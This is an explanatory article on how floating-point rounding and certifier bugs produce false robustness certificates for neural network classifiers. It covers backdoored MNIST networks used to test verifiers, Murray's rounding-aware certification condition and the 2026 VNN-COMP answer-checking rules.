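Most soundness proofs treat a network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited digits. A computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the deployed network differs slightly from the one in the proof. The certifier's own calculations also round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and the certifier.

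### How one addition can change a label

Networks often run in single precision (float32), which keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), it can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, added from left to right, therefore gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Double precision (float64) keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1 in either order, but the same error occurs when 2⁵³ replaces 2²⁴.

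A variant of the small network shows how this can produce a false certificate. Suppose its designer adds 2²⁴ to the score of A and then subtracts it again, which changes nothing in real arithmetic. At input 1 the margin is 1, so a certifier with K = 1 certifies the input for ε = 0.9. But single precision rounds the sum with 2²⁴ to an even number. At x = 1.8 the score of A therefore comes out as 2 instead of 2.8, while the score of B is 2.6. The network outputs B at a distance of 0.8 from an input certified for A.

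Rounding errors in ordinary networks are far smaller. In single precision, one rounding of a score near 3 moves it by at most about 10⁻⁷, so it can change the label only where the margin is about that small. Certificates are most exposed when the smallest margin in the ball is close to zero, and complete verifiers issue such certificates by design. For example, at input 0 of the original small network, a complete verifier certifies a budget of 2 − 10⁻⁹, where the smallest margin is only 10⁻⁹. Murray cites a 2021 attack that got false certificates from complete verifiers by searching for inputs almost exactly ε from the boundary.

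### The network in the proof and the network in use

Some certifiers account for rounding by rounding the lower end of every computed interval down and the upper end up. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, this gives the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both possible results. For 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, every step is exact, so the interval contains only 1. If the deployed network adds the terms in the first order, it gets 0, which is outside that interval.

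*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the network in real arithmetic, and practically sound if it bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. The paper proves that outward rounding gives theoretical soundness but not practical soundness, unless the verifier is given the order of addition. Zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly have the same problem because they reduce to interval arithmetic when the network only adds constants.

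People who run a network rarely control the order in which it adds terms, which depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

To test actual verifiers, researchers planted backdoors in an MNIST classifier. Each backdoor contains a neuron that adds up constants chosen so that the total depends on the arithmetic precision or the order of addition. One total leaves the network's predictions unchanged, while another alters them and lowers accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. Two of the backdoored networks are sensitive to precision and three to order. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, the first order-sensitive network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches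 of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A verifier caught a backdoor if it certified none of them.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

Szász and colleagues say the four that caught Order 2 probably did so by luck, because their intervals were wider or they happened to add in a different order. Order 3 adds 512 ones, then a huge constant, then subtracts the constant. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if the constant comes first, every 1 disappears and the total is 0. None of the eight deployment settings the researchers tried triggered this backdoor, so its row of failures shows a missing guarantee rather than a failure observed in use. The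 precision backdoor is more worrying in practice because an operator triggers it just by verifying a network in double precision and running it in single precision.

All of these attacks require control of the weights. Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, but they note that interval bounds cover the deployed network if its order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules.

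### Errors in the certifier's own code

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false certificates. Tobler et al. found three bugs in the reference certifier for GloRo networks, including one that made it certify any output whose scores were all equal.

The score of ⊥ is a maximum over the rivals of the predicted class. The code should have excluded only the predicted class from the comparison, but it excluded every class whose score equalled that of the predicted class. When all the scores are equal, no rival remains, so the score of ⊥ becomes minus infinity and the network never abstains. At x = 2 in the small network, both scores are 3. With K = 1, the score of ⊥ should be 3 + ε and the network should abstain, but the faulty code certifies the input at every budget. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent.

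The second fault made K too small. The code estimated the norm of each layer by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer's weights to a vector until the vector points in the direction the layer stretches most. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before rescaling it. In layers with very small weights, this shrank the vector at each step and lowered the estimate. Tobler et al. exploited the fault by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer in an ordinary MNIST network and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 budget of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

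The third fault came from rounding. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code computed K = 0 and certified every input at every budget.

Even without the bug, power iteration is unsuitable for certification because it approaches the norm from below. For example, a layer that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged has norm 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), power iteration gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, each of which makes the certified radius too large. Tobler et al. instead use Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, squaring the norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the norm, and undoes the squaring with further square roots. For the same layer, it gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

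They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal statement of what it should do. The certifier calculates with exact fractions and accounts for the error whenever it rounds. It computes the bounds once per network, which took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 one. Certifying each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without added constants.

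This extra rigour caused few refusals. The verified certifier accepted 95.74% of the MNIST test images, while the faulty one accepted 95.76%. On CIFAR-10, the verified certifier accepted 0.3 percentage points fewer. These small differences suggest that the faults did little to inflate published results for honestly trained networks, although Tobler et al. trained their own networks and did not recheck the published ones.

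### False certificates from a verified certifier

The verified certifier's specification still describes a network that runs in real arithmetic. Murray, who helped develop the certifier, tested whether rounding errors matter in practice. A Lipschitz certifier overestimates how fast the margin can fall, and this overestimate might be large enough to cover the rounding errors.

It does not always do so. Starting from test images, Murray used an attack to cross the decision boundary and then moved back in ever smaller steps until the certifier issued a certificate. For each of the three networks that Tobler et al. had trained, this search found 30 pairs of inputs within the certified distance to which the network gave different labels. The distances depend on the number format:

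| Format | Distances at which certificates fail |
|---|---|
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |

The budgets for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, so the float32 failures are too small to matter to an operator. A search at the full budgets found no ordinary images that refute certificates for test images.

Murray then altered the MNIST network's weights much as in the variant of the small network, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Accuracy barely changed (98.33% instead of 98.40%), and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found another image within the budget that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10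 network's certificates. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss some.

A larger K would not prevent this, because rounding can make a score jump by a fixed amount between two arbitrarily close inputs. The network as executed therefore has no Lipschitz constant. In the variant of the small network, the score of A jumps from 2 to 4 at x = 2.

### The corrected condition

Murray's solution keeps the K of the real-arithmetic network and adds a safety margin for rounding. The certifier issues a certificate only if, for every rival class,

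computed margin at x > Kε + E_x + E_ball,

where E_x bounds the rounding error in the margin at x and E_ball bounds it at every other point in the ball. Both terms are necessary. The certifier observes the rounded margin at x, which may be up to E_x above the real one. The real margin can then fall by up to Kε on the way to another point x′, and the rounded margin at x′ may be up to E_ball below the real one there.

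The certifier computes these errors layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the layer's norm and adds a new error that grows with the size of the layer's inputs and the number of terms it sums. The certifier also checks that no input in the ball produces a value too large for the number format.

In the variant of the small network, adding 2²⁴ can introduce an error of 1, so E_x and E_ball together total at least 2. The computed margin of A never exceeds 2, so the certifier refuses every input with label A. On Murray's altered networks, the corrected certifier also certified nothing at the usual budgets, and it refused to issue any of the false certificates from the first search.

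This method does not depend on the order in which a network adds. For a sum of n products, a standard bound on the error is (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ the bound is about 6, so the result must lie between −5 and 7. That range includes both 0 and 1, but it is much wider than necessary. However, the machine-checked version of Murray's proof covers only sums added from the first term to the last, and the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

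At float16, the unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the relative error in one sum could exceed 100%, and the certifier rejects the CIFAR-10 network outright. It also certified no inputs for the other networks at float16. Many accelerators multiply in float16 and add in float32, which would reduce the error, but Murray leaves this case to future work.

The certifier accepts only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory also covers other activations that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as the absolute value, but it excludes sigmoid and tanh. Murray expects that skip connections and batch normalisation would each require one more error term.

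### How many certificates the corrections cost

Every allowance for rounding raises the margin that an input needs, so some robust inputs lose their certificates. Murray reports these shares of certified test inputs in single precision:

| Dataset | ε | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
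| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision to measure the actual sizes of the rounding errors and neuron values. This recovered about half of the lost certificates on CIFAR-10.

The search at full budgets found no false certificates on the unaltered CIFAR-10 network, so most of the 27 points lost there are probably false refusals. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but lost only about one point, so network size does not explain the refusals. CIFAR-10 images have larger norms, which raise the rounding bound, and a smaller budget, which keeps Kε low. As a result, the rounding terms were on average slightly larger than Kε.

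Outward rounding throughout the calculation can reduce certified accuracy even more. GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, widens its bounds at every multiplication, and the widening compounds through the layers. Its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network was 41.3% without outward rounding and 0.02% with its single-precision analysis. Murray also tried a more generous configuration that undercounts the rounding, but it reached only 3.0%. Murray's networks were trained for Lipschitz certificates, which favours his method in a direct comparison, but GPUPoly's loss is measured against its own result without rounding.

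Neither tool lost any certificates in double precision, so an operator who can run the network in that format can get the stronger guarantee with almost no extra refusals.

### How the 2026 competition checks answers

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small fixed tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because a property may hold for the stated region but fail for a slightly larger one.

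In 2026 the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly. The organisers ran it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and ignored any output the tool reported. If the resulting output met the conditions for a counterexample exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and could refute another tool's proof. If the output missed those conditions by no more than 10⁻⁴, the organisers classed the counterexample as "correct with tolerance". The tool still got full points, but other tools were not penalised for claiming a proof.

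Suppose the property is that the small network outputs A everywhere within 1.99995 of input 0. This is true, with a smallest margin of 0.00005. A tool that submits x = 2 as a counterexample fails, because that point lies just outside the ball. But a tool gets full points either for proving the property or for submitting x = 1.99995 as a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since the reference program also rounds and a borderline case could come out differently on another machine.

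False proofs are harder to detect. SoundnessBench, a set of 60 instances in the regular track, contains synthetic problems, some with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. A tool that claims a proof for a problem with a hidden counterexample is unsound. The answers are also known for the SAT ReLU benchmark, where half of the 100 formulas are satisfiable and half are not.

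Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV and n2v had no penalties in the regular track, which includes SoundnessBench. Their developers say the tools entered every regular benchmark. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one penalty each, nnenum had 58, and Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. These totals do not distinguish rounding errors from other faults.

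A lack of penalties is also weaker evidence of soundness than it seems, because even on SoundnessBench a false proof could go unpenalised if no tool found the hidden counterexample. The organisers plan to explore using known answers in future editions.

Five tools, including ACT, do not list SoundnessBench among the benchmarks they entered. Entering it would not have settled the doubts about ACT's 200 vision transformer proofs, because SoundnessBench contains only simple feedforward and residual networks. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof with its verdict, so that checking a claim like ACT's would no longer depend on another tool finding a counterexample.
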